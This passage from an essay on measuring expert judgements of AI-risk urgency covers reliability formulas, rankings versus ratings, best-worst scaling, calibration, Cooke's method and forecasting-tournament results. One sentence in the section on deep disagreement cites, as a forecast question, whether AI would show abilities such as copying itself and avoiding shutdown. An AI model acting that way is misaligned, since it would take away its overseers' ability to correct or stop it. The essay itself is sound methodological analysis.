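Measured reliabilities mostly fall in the upper rows of the table. For the psychiatrists, the formula raises reliability from 0.269 for one rater to 0.525 for the average of three. At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of one reviewer was 0.26, and *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives 0.38 to 0.55 for average ratings there, depending on the research area. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but few funders can afford that many.

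The right r for the formula depends on the design. If the same experts rate every risk and only the ranking matters, r should be the reliability for order. If different experts rate each risk, as in the Delphi study of AI risks, differences in how generously they rate don't cancel out between risks, so r should be the lower reliability for level.

An interviewer who asks about only one risk can't estimate r, but can still estimate how precise the panel's average is. If ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the average of twenty has a standard error of 2/√20, or about 0.45. Another twenty experts of the same kind would probably give an average within about 1.3 points of the first, since both averages contain sampling error. Twenty ratings are therefore enough to tell an average of 9 from a 6, but not an 8 from a 7.5.

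### When experts make the same mistake

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent, so it overstates the reliability of their average when they share errors. Suppose real differences between the risks have variance V = 1 and each expert's error has variance E = 4, so that one expert's reliability is r = 0.2. Suppose also that a quarter of the error variance is shared because the experts have all read the same report, which exaggerates some risks and plays down others. Averaging sixteen experts' ratings shrinks the private part of the error variance from 3 to 3/16, or 0.19, but the shared part stays at 1 however many experts there are. Real differences then account for 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.19), or 46%, of the variance in the averages, compared with 80% under the formula. The average of sixteen such experts is as reliable as that of about 3.4 independent ones, and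 a thousand would be equivalent to slightly fewer than 4.

An analyst who had only the scores would see none of this. A shared mistake makes the ratings less valid, but it also makes the experts agree more, so the apparent reliability of one expert rises from 0.2 to (1 + 1) / (1 + 4) = 0.4. The formula then gives 0.91 for the average of sixteen experts.

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) show in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* how easily raters share an error. At NeurIPS 2022 they took ten reviews of papers and lengthened them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for instance by repeating the summary and copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 evaluators either an original or a padded review to score from 1 to 7. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on average. More evaluators would only have measured that bias more precisely.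 Length may also bias anyone who rates how worried experts sounded from their transcripts, since some experts talk much longer than others.

The regular discussions inside AI companies that Field and colleagues heard about could also give experts a shared error. If those discussions make a problem seem more or less urgent than it is, the ratings of everyone who takes part will be skewed the same way. Ten people from one company may therefore add little more than two would, and the choice of experts can matter more than the number interviewed.

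There is some evidence against this worry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy specialists on the LEAP panel. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce, so a shared profession doesn't seem to shift forecasts much. A shared employer might, but the comparison is a weak test of company culture because only 20 of the 76 industry experts in LEAP's early surveys worked for one of five leading AI companies, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

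### When disagreement is information

So far we have treated disagreement as error to average away. That makes sense when thermometer readings vary or a reviewer scores the same proposal differently at different times of day, but less so when experts disagree because they have different knowledge or goals.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues suggests that experts disagree more about moderate vulnerability than about extreme vulnerability. Besides severity, the experts rated how vulnerable each of seven groups, such as AI developers or the general public, was to each risk, from 1 to 5. A rating counted as a consensus when at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% were on the median itself. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

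Some of this comes from the scale. Experts who think a group is very vulnerable and experts who think it is hopelessly exposed both have to answer 5, so they look more alike than they are. A median of 3 can come from a panel evenly split between experts who think the group is safe and experts who think it is in danger.

If a panel's average urgency rating is 9 out of 10, at most one expert in nine can have answered 1. If the average is 5.5, half the panel may have answered 1 and the other half 10. A reader can learn very little from an average near the middle without seeing the individual scores.

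Grant reviewing shows a related but lopsided pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time about whether weaker proposals deserved funding, but only 33% to 35% of the time about the best ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis of NIH grants in which review scores helped to predict later success only in the top 2%. Between there and the top 20%, where funders usually draw the line, the scores predicted success barely better than chance. An extra decimal place in an average is therefore least useful for choosing among good proposals, where the decisions are hardest.

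Saeri and colleagues also regard the disputes over vulnerability as mostly factual, because better evidence about who is exposed to a risk could in principle settle them, and the disputes over responsibility as mostly about values. For example, experts may agree on every fact about a company that rents out computing power and still differ over whether it should answer for what its customers' AI does.

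An urgency rating mixes the two. One expert may rate a risk 9 and another 5 because the first expects the danger in two years and the second in ten, and time or research will show who was closer. Or they may both expect it in ten years but differ over how much certainty a government needs before it spends public money. Averaging the two dates might give a better estimate than either, but when the experts differ over public money, averaging their ratings gives 7, which neither believes, and hides from the minister a choice that is the minister's to make. Jafari and colleagues make the same complaint about averaging their psychiatrists' judgments.

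Even when experts disagree for legitimate reasons, a single rating is no more dependable. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 °C from one moment to the next is no use, however good the reason for the variation. An official who hears from only one expert still gets a number that would have been quite different if another expert had answered.

### The uncertainty inside one expert

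Comparing experts' ratings can't show how unsure each expert is. Suppose twenty experts all think a technology has an even chance of arriving soon. Each would rate the risk 10 if it does and 4 if it doesn't, so each says 7. The ratings are identical, and a reader would take this for confidence, although all twenty expect the right rating to turn out to be either 4 or 10.

LEAP is able to measure this hidden part because it asks for more than one number. For many questions, each expert gives a middle estimate and also a low and a high one, with a 25% chance that the truth lies below the low figure and a 25% chance that it lies above the high one. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers and split the total variation in two:

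total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and another expects 20%, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Each expert's variance is 25, and the variance between their two estimates is also 25, so uncertainty and disagreement each make up half of the total variance of 50. Someone who saw only the two estimates would calculate a standard deviation of 5 instead of √50, or about 7.1.

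The actual answers to that question were close to this even split. The median estimate was 18% of American working hours. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and a quarter said 30% or more. The typical expert's own low and high estimates were 9% and 28%, nearly the same range as the middle half of the panel's answers. Across all the questions of this kind, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%.

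The split is not always even. When Karger and colleagues asked economists about growth, employment and inequality, the economists' own uncertainty made up about 80% of the variation in most forecasts for 2030, and about 60% for the share of people in the labour force in 2050. In LEAP, the general public's own uncertainty accounted for only 37%. Survey design can also change this percentage. Karger and colleagues showed respondents past values of each quantity, and admit that people may have relied on them too heavily. If so, the economists' central estimates moved closer together without anyone becoming more certain.

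Interviewers can remedy this by asking one more question after the rating: what are the lowest and highest reasonable ratings, and what would have to be true for each? A policymaker can learn what to watch for from an answer such as "7, but a 4 if the technology stalls and a 10 if it doesn't", but not from the 7 alone.

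## Would ranking or choosing tell us more than scoring?

If an expert rates every risk 8 or 9, a minister with staff for only one new programme has little basis for deciding which risk to address first, even if the interviewer has also asked carefully about the expert's uncertainty. The interviewer can instead ask the expert to rank the risks or choose between them.

### Why nearly everything gets a high score

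People who score items one at a time can call everything important, because giving one risk a 9 doesn't leave fewer points for the next. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, attribute this habit to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good-enough answer instead of looking for the best one. When every item on a list sounds important, the easiest good-enough answer is to pick a point near the top of the scale and use it for everything.

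Krosnick and Alwin studied 468 American adults who had rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, good manners and obedience, on a five-step scale. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 11% gave the same rating to all but one or two. People with less schooling did this more often, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who interviews experts. But Krosnick and Alwin also expected parents to draw finer distinctions than people without children, since parents have more reason to think about the subject, and they found no sign of it, so caring about a topic doesn't seem to prevent people from giving nearly everything the same rating.

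Experts may have other reasons for high scores. Interviewers mostly ask about risks that somebody already considers serious, so a row of 9s can be an honest answer. Giving a low score can also feel like slighting the colleagues who work on that risk. Shan and colleagues cite research on a similar pressure in online markets, where customers don't like to hurt sellers. On Airbnb, 74% of guest reviews give five stars.

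### An experiment with parents

The adults who rated the 13 qualities were part of an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey. Alwin and Krosnick used it to compare ratings with rankings in *The measurement of values in surveys*. A random third of the sample rated the qualities. The rest picked the three most desirable from the same list, then the best of those three, then the three least important, then the least important of all. These answers sort the qualities into ordered groups of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1, which settles the order of 55 of the 78 possible pairs.

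*The Measurement of Values for Children*, an earlier version of the article, gives the results for 973 parents. On average, ratings and rankings put the qualities in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966, where 1 means identical. Honesty came first and acting "like a boy" or "like a girl" came last with both methods. If a policymaker only wants to know how a large group orders a list, ratings do nearly as well and are quicker. The paper cites one estimate that ranking takes three times as long.

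The two methods gave different results for individual parents. In the ratings, parents who valued independence (good judgement, curiosity) also tended to value conformity (obedience, good manners). In the rankings, parents who valued one more tended to value the other less. Education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the differences in how much parents favoured independence over conformity when the parents ranked, but only 27% when they rated.

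In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) attribute the discrepancy to the people who rated everything alike. Once they removed those people, the ratings gave much the same results as rankings usually do. They suggest that ranking may be the better method. In the 1987 report, after allowing for each person's general tendency to rate high or low, the correlation between the two values was −0.12 in the full sample and fell to −0.47 as they removed more of the people who made few distinctions.

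This is good evidence that a minority of respondents can distort correlations, but weaker evidence that rankings are closer to the truth. A ranking creates some opposition between values because moving obedience up means moving something else down. Someone who sincerely prizes both obedience and curiosity can't express that in a ranking, and their ratings look the same as those of someone who didn't bother to choose. Removing both kinds of people would make the remaining ratings resemble rankings even if rankings were no more accurate. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argued instead, in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, that ratings are the more valid measure. An expert on urgency may also sincerely believe that three risks all need work this year, and an interviewer who accepts only a ranking would never find out.

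### Four ways to make an expert choose

The table shows how much work each method takes. For best-worst choice, it assumes one and a half times as many groups of four as there are risks.

| Method | Work for 8 risks | Work for 24 risks | Shows the size of gaps? | Shows whether anything is urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each risk | 8 scores | 24 scores | Roughly | Roughly |
| Full ranking | A list of 8 | A list of 24 | No | No |
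| Paired comparison | 28 choices | 276 choices | Only across many experts | No |
| Best-worst choice | 24 choices in 12 groups | 72 choices in 36 groups | Only across many answers | No |
| Sharing out 100 points | 8 numbers that add up to 100 | 24 numbers that add up to 100 | Yes | No |

In a full ranking, the expert puts all the risks in order, perhaps by sorting cards on a table. Sorting eight cards takes a few minutes, but sorting twenty-four is tedious, and the middle of the order is mostly guesswork. Saeri and colleagues considered a full ranking for their Delphi study and decided against it, partly because the people who tested the survey found it artificial to rank beyond the top few. Picking from both ends of the list, as the parents did, is a good compromise.

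A ranking doesn't show how far apart the risks are or how urgent they are overall. Experts A and C in the invented panel would give identical rankings. If the two use the scale alike, A's much higher scores mean that A wants work on all three risks to start soon, while C may be content to wait. An easy fix is to ask each expert to draw a line across their ranking, with the risks that need work within two years above it. The line can go at the top or bottom if none or all of the risks do. "Within two years" probably means much the same to every expert, which isn't true of an 8.

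In a paired comparison, the expert sees two risks at a time and says which is more urgent. Each question is easy, but n risks make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which soon becomes too many for an interview. The method does expose confusion, because an expert who puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X either can't tell the three apart or has changed what "urgent" means along the way.

With many experts, the share who prefer one risk to another gives some idea of the gap between them, since 95% suggests a larger gap than 55%. But the share also depends on how much the experts agree. In the invented panel, four experts put Y one point above X. If D had done the same, all five would have preferred Y, although none of them thought the gap was more than a point.

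In best-worst choice, the expert sees four risks at a time and names the most urgent and the least urgent. If the four are cyberattacks, false information, job losses and power concentration, and the expert picks cyberattacks as most urgent and job losses as least, then cyberattacks rank above the other three, and false information and power concentration both rank above job losses. The two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of false information and power concentration unknown. Each risk appears in several groups, and its score is the share of times experts chose it as most urgent minus the share of times they chose it as least urgent. A risk that appears six times, with three choices as most urgent and one as least, scores 3/6 − 1/6, or 0.33.

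Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. They collected the same number of answers by best-worst choice and by a nine-point rating scale. Workers who rated a term again, minutes or days later, changed their rating 37% of the time. They then split each method's answers into random halves and compared the orders that the halves produced. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for awkward items such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17.

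Ten ratings per term were about as reliable as three best-worst answers per term. Best-worst answers save less effort than it might seem, because each one means reading four terms and making two choices. Per term, that is twelve readings and six choices, against ten readings and ten ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how tiring either method was. A description of a risk also takes longer to read than a word. The terms in their study ranged from very negative to very positive, and a list of risks that are all serious would be harder for both methods.

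For an interview, 24 choices about eight risks is probably too many. A researcher could divide the groups among several experts, but would then get scores for the panel and not for each person. The scores also don't show how urgent the risks are overall. Each group adds one "most" and one "least", so if every risk appears equally often, the scores average zero whether the risks are all emergencies or all minor.

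**Sharing out 100 points.** The expert divides 100 points among the risks in proportion to their urgency. The fixed total prevents the expert from scoring every risk high, and the shares show how far apart the risks are. For example, an expert who gives one risk 40 points and another 10 sees a big difference between them. But the expert has to do arithmetic while thinking about the risks, and with 24 risks the average share is only about 4 points. Bottomley and Doyle (2013) report that, in earlier research, people's answers were more consistent from one occasion to the next when they rated items directly than when they shared out points.

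*A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (2001) tested an easier variant. People gave the most important item 100 and rated the others relative to it. When they repeated the task, their answers were somewhat more consistent than ordinary ratings from 0 to 100. Answers were much less consistent when people started by giving the least important item 10. An interviewer could use the first version by saying, "Call the most urgent one 100. Where would you put the others?" The most urgent risk gets 100 even if the expert thinks it can wait ten years, so this method needs the two-year line as well.

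### Eighth by choice, twentieth by score

Saeri and colleagues asked experts both to estimate severity and to pick up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them as causes of harm over the next five years, and the two methods ranked the risks differently. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI came eighth by number of picks and 20th by mean severity. Competitive dynamics tied for first on severity but was not among the five most-picked risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities were in the top five by both measures.

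Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons. Experts may have picked risks from outside their own field because those risks come easily to mind, and they may have cared about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. Both are plausible for overreliance. A cybersecurity expert can watch colleagues trust a chatbot too much without having studied the problem, and the damage may not look much like the deaths and financial losses on the scale.

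The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of choosing rather than scoring, though, because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from all 24. The questions also differed, since "most concerned" can reflect likelihood and personal experience as well as severity. Someone could separate these explanations by checking how often the experts who rated the severity of overreliance also picked it as a top concern. If they picked it about as rarely as its severity rank suggests, most of its support came from experts in other areas.

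Ranks also make small differences look large. With the top five severity scores almost tied, a risk could drop several places because a few experts changed their scores by a few points. Picking three has the opposite weakness, because a risk that every expert considers the fourth most worrying gets no votes. Even weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, got votes from only 26.8% of the experts, about twice the 12.5% that each risk would get if everyone picked three at random. A list of the "top five concerns" hides this wide spread of opinion.

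### Comparing two scores from two people

All of these methods need each expert to consider several risks. If one expert has rated only risk 1 and another only risk 2, neither has anything to rank, but Wang and Shah prove that the two ratings still have some use.

The setup has two risks and two raters. A coin toss decides who rates which risk, and each rater can use the scale in any way, as long as they always give a more urgent risk a higher score. The analyst sees the two scores and has to say which risk is more urgent, and a random guess is right half the time.

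No fixed rule does better than guessing in every case. Suppose two raters each score one of two risks, assigned at random, and the rule picks the risk with the higher score. If the true values lie between 0 and 1, one rater reports them exactly, and the other always adds 1, the rule always picks the second rater's risk and is right half the time. Any other fixed rule must sometimes pick the risk with the lower score. Say it does so for scores of 7 and 5 under one of the two assignments. If either rater would give the more urgent risk a 7 and the other a 5, the rule is wrong under that assignment, which happens half the time, so it can't be right more than half the time overall.

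Wang and Shah show that comparing average or median scores can also do no better than guessing, however many people score each risk. One rater whose bias outweighs everyone else's is enough to make averages fail this way.

Their solution is to follow the higher score with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores:

probability of picking the higher-scored risk = (1 + w(gap)) / 2

Here w is any function that keeps rising with the gap and is at least 0 but less than 1, such as w(x) = x/(1 + x). With that function, a gap of 0 gives a coin toss, and a gap of 1 gives the higher score a 75% chance.

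The lenient and strict experts from the first section are an example. For a risk with true urgency x, the lenient expert answers 5 + x/2 and the strict one answers 1 + x/2. Suppose risk 1 has a true urgency of 8 and risk 2 has a true urgency of 2.

- If the lenient expert rates risk 1, the scores are 9 and 2. The gap is 7, so the rule picks the higher score, which is correct, with probability (1 + 7/8)/2, or about 94%.
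- If the lenient expert rates risk 2, the scores are 5 for risk 1 and 6 for risk 2. The gap is 1, and the higher score is now wrong. The rule picks the right risk only 25% of the time.

Each case is equally likely, so the rule is right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for always following the higher score. The lenient expert's score is higher in both cases, but the gap is wider when that expert has the more urgent risk. This is true of any two raters when one always scores higher, because both give higher scores to more urgent risks. So the rule follows the higher score more often when that score belongs to the more urgent risk. If neither rater always scores higher, the higher score is correct under both assignments, or correct under one and tied under the other, and the rule still beats a coin toss.

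The guaranteed gain can be tiny. If the two risks have urgencies of 6 and 5, the gaps are 4.5 and 3.5, and the rule is right about 51% of the time. There is no minimum gain, because the two urgencies can be arbitrarily close. On a ten-point scale, an expert may also give both risks the same whole number. This breaks the assumption that a more urgent risk always gets a higher score, and the gain can then be zero. The rule can also do worse than following the higher score. If both experts had reported the true urgencies of 6 and 5, following the higher score would always have been right, but the randomised rule would have been right only 75% of the time.

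Small gains add up over many raters. Wang and Shah pair the raters, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. The vote would be right about 72% of the time with ten independent pairs like the first example, but only about 52% with ten like the second.

The guarantee also depends on assigning risks at random. If the lenient expert is a specialist on risk 2 and always rates that one, the analyst sees only the scores of 5 and 6, and the rule is right 25% of the time, much worse than guessing. The theorem doesn't cover the Delphi study, where experts rated the risks they knew, or most interviews, where experts are picked for their knowledge of a particular risk. An interviewer who can assign two risks at random must have experts who know both, and could ask each of them which is more urgent. The rule is more useful when each person can see only one item, as when a company shows each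 visitor one of two website designs.

Wang and Shah also prove a version for longer lists, in which each rater scores two items and every true order is equally likely at the start. Again, a method that uses the scores recovers the full order more often than any method that uses only the rankings. So it would be sensible for an interviewer to collect both rankings and scores, asking for the ranking first so that the expert has to compare the risks. If the expert ranks three risks and then scores them all 9, the interviewer knows which one to address if there is money for only one, and that the expert doesn't think the other two can wait.

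## Can urgency ratings be checked against what happens?

Scores and rankings show only what an expert thinks. To find out whether the expert is right, someone has to compare those judgements with what happens, as people do with weather forecasts.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 30 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at 30%. A single day can't show this, because a 30% chance is consistent with either rain or no rain. The table shows the record of an invented expert who made 80 forecasts using only four probabilities.

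| Probability given | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

This expert is well calibrated at 10% and 40% but overconfident at 90%. If the expert were perfectly calibrated, 14 or fewer of twenty 90% forecasts would come true only about 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The gap at 70% is weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated expert would get 11 or fewer right about 11% of the time.

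A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Of the 80 events, 35 happened, so someone who said 44% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone tell which events were more likely. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The overconfident expert scores 0.21, better than the 0.25 of the person who always said 44%.

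Large groups of forecasters can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on research that compared forecasts from four platforms with the outcomes of about one million questions and contracts. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

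### Why nobody can score an 8

No event can show that an urgency rating of 8 out of 10 was right or wrong. Suppose an expert gives that rating to the theft of AI model files, and two years later thieves copy a company's best model. The theft doesn't confirm the 8, because a colleague who rated the risk 5 never ruled out a theft. If no theft happens, the expert can still defend the rating by saying that companies took the warning seriously or were lucky.

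An analyst could still collect hundreds of ratings and count how often problems rated 8 turned out worse than those rated 4. That would test whether ratings predict harm, but urgency is the value lost by delay, V(0) − V(t) in the first section's formula. Measuring it would require comparing what happens if people start work now with what happens if they start later, and an analyst can observe only one of these outcomes for each problem.

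### Turning a rating into claims that can fail

An interviewer can get closer to a checkable answer by asking about each part of that comparison. After the 8, the interviewer might ask, "If companies start a major security programme in January 2027, what is the chance that a leading AI company confirms by the end of 2030 that thieves have copied the complete files of its best model? What is the chance if they start in January 2028 and everything else is the same?"

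Suppose the expert puts the chance of theft at 20% with an early start and 30% after a year's delay. If a theft would do 500 units of harm, the delay adds 0.10 × 500 = 50 units of expected harm. A second expert, who also gave a rating of 8, answers 40% and 42%. This expert's estimate for an early start is twice as high, but the delay adds only 10 units of expected harm. An interviewer who asked only for ratings would have concluded that the two experts agreed.

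These are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses the example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander lists conditional ones among the remaining challenges. They are also harder to check, because only the forecast for the start date that companies actually choose can be scored. If the question leaves out the words "everything else is the same", an expert might also reason that companies would start early only if spies were already at work, and so give the early start the higher chance of theft.

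A checkable claim needs a named event, a threshold and a date. For example, in the ninth LEAP survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

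The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Forecasters who had expected a government to step in soon were right about the politics but got no credit. Exact wording makes a claim easy to score, but a forecast can then miss on a technicality, so asking two or three related questions is safer than asking one.

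Even good questions may do little to settle a deep disagreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse). After eight weeks the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

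The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the whole period. They came close to agreeing on importance, and much of their remaining disagreement was about urgency.

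### The tournament's first results

The best-known test of experts in this field is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, as well as superforecasters (people who had done well in earlier forecasting contests). *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, gave the first accuracy results, which cover 38 of the 172 questions.

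Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to that result and to AI's scores on three standard tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
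|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. Four surprises in the same direction seem like stronger evidence, but they aren't four independent tests, because anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI would have missed on all of them.

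On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 4.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected 3.50. It cost 7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60. The machines removed 0.01. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

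Specialists and trained forecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group from the worst, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the results don't support a general rule that either kind is better. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that such formulas do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions were about. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's.

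The institute also found that forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. A policymaker who listened only to the most accurate participants would therefore have heard much the same range of opinion. Nobody can yet test whether the more accurate forecasters are also better at judging distant dangers.

Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI scores on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts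 with results and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most, while AI experts were somewhat closer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

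The median LEAP expert did better on the same subject, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. A 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 if the event happens. But an expert who expected the solution in 2039 could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2026, and that thirteen-year difference matters a great deal when judging urgency. An interviewer should therefore ask for probabilities at two or three dates.

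All of this evidence is about what AI can do. Todd adds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and economic output by now. Experts who underestimated how quickly capabilities would advance may or may not have also underestimated how soon harm would occur.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about forecasters' larger views from their record of predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 generally also predicted higher test scores for 2025, so the actual scores are some check on their larger views. But a person who considers the tests a poor guide to human-level AI can expect rapidly rising scores and still think it is decades away, and the scores are almost no check on that view.

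### Cooke's method

An analyst can test experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows, instead of waiting years for a record to build up. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the standard way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers about ten test questions from their own field, along with the real questions. For each question, the expert gives a low figure (with a 5% chance that the truth is below it), a middle figure (50%) and a high figure (95%).

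The truth should then fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p_1 to p_4 and the shares in the expert's actual answers s_1 to s_4. For N test questions, the mismatch is

2N × [s_1 ln(s_1/p_1) + s_2 ln(s_2/p_2) + s_3 ln(s_3/p_3) + s_4 ln(s_4/p_4)]

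and a share of zero adds nothing. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance.

Suppose expert H answers ten questions, and the truth falls between the low and middle figures five times and between the middle and high figures five times. The mismatch is 2.1 and the calibration score is 0.55. Expert J gives much narrower ranges, and the truth falls below the low figure three times, between the low and middle figures twice, between the middle and high figures twice, and above the high figure three times. The mismatch is 15.0 and the score is 0.002.

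Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by an informativeness score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. If J scores 2 for informativeness and H scores 1, their weights are 0.0036 and 0.55, so H gets more than 99% of the total. Calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds while informativeness usually varies much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

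H may just have been lucky on ten questions. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and checking them on the rest. On a score that combines calibration and informativeness, weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about 0.1% of the time if the methods were equally good. That is a strong record, although Cooke invented the method. The advantage came entirely from informativeness, since on the held-back questions the weighted panels were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated. An official who is mainly worried about outcomes outside the stated range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

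This is hard to apply to urgency because nobody has a list of problems that records how much harm delay does in each. Analysts could still partly test urgency ratings through the ratio of reaction time to time left. They could test judgements of reaction time by asking experts how many months companies took to fix past security flaws, or how long governments took to bring past safety laws into force, and checking the answers against the records. They could test judgements of the time left with questions about AI progress over the next six months. Neither kind of question would test how much harm an expert expects, or how much certainty the expert thinks a government needs before it acts. Ten test questions with three figures each would also take most of an hour's interview.

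### A 21.5% chance or a 0.35% chance

No analyst has weighted the AI risk experts in this way, and their unweighted estimates differ greatly between studies. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues report average estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 of 12.8% to 21.5% for the five most severe risks. In a footnote, they compare these with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% from forecasting tournaments. The lowest Delphi figure is about 37 times the highest tournament figure.

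Saeri and colleagues warn that such comparisons are difficult because the definitions differ. Their panel counted a million deaths, losses of 100 billion dollars or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. More recent forecasts that use the stricter definition are still low. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an automated forecast by four leading AI models put it at 0.47% in September.

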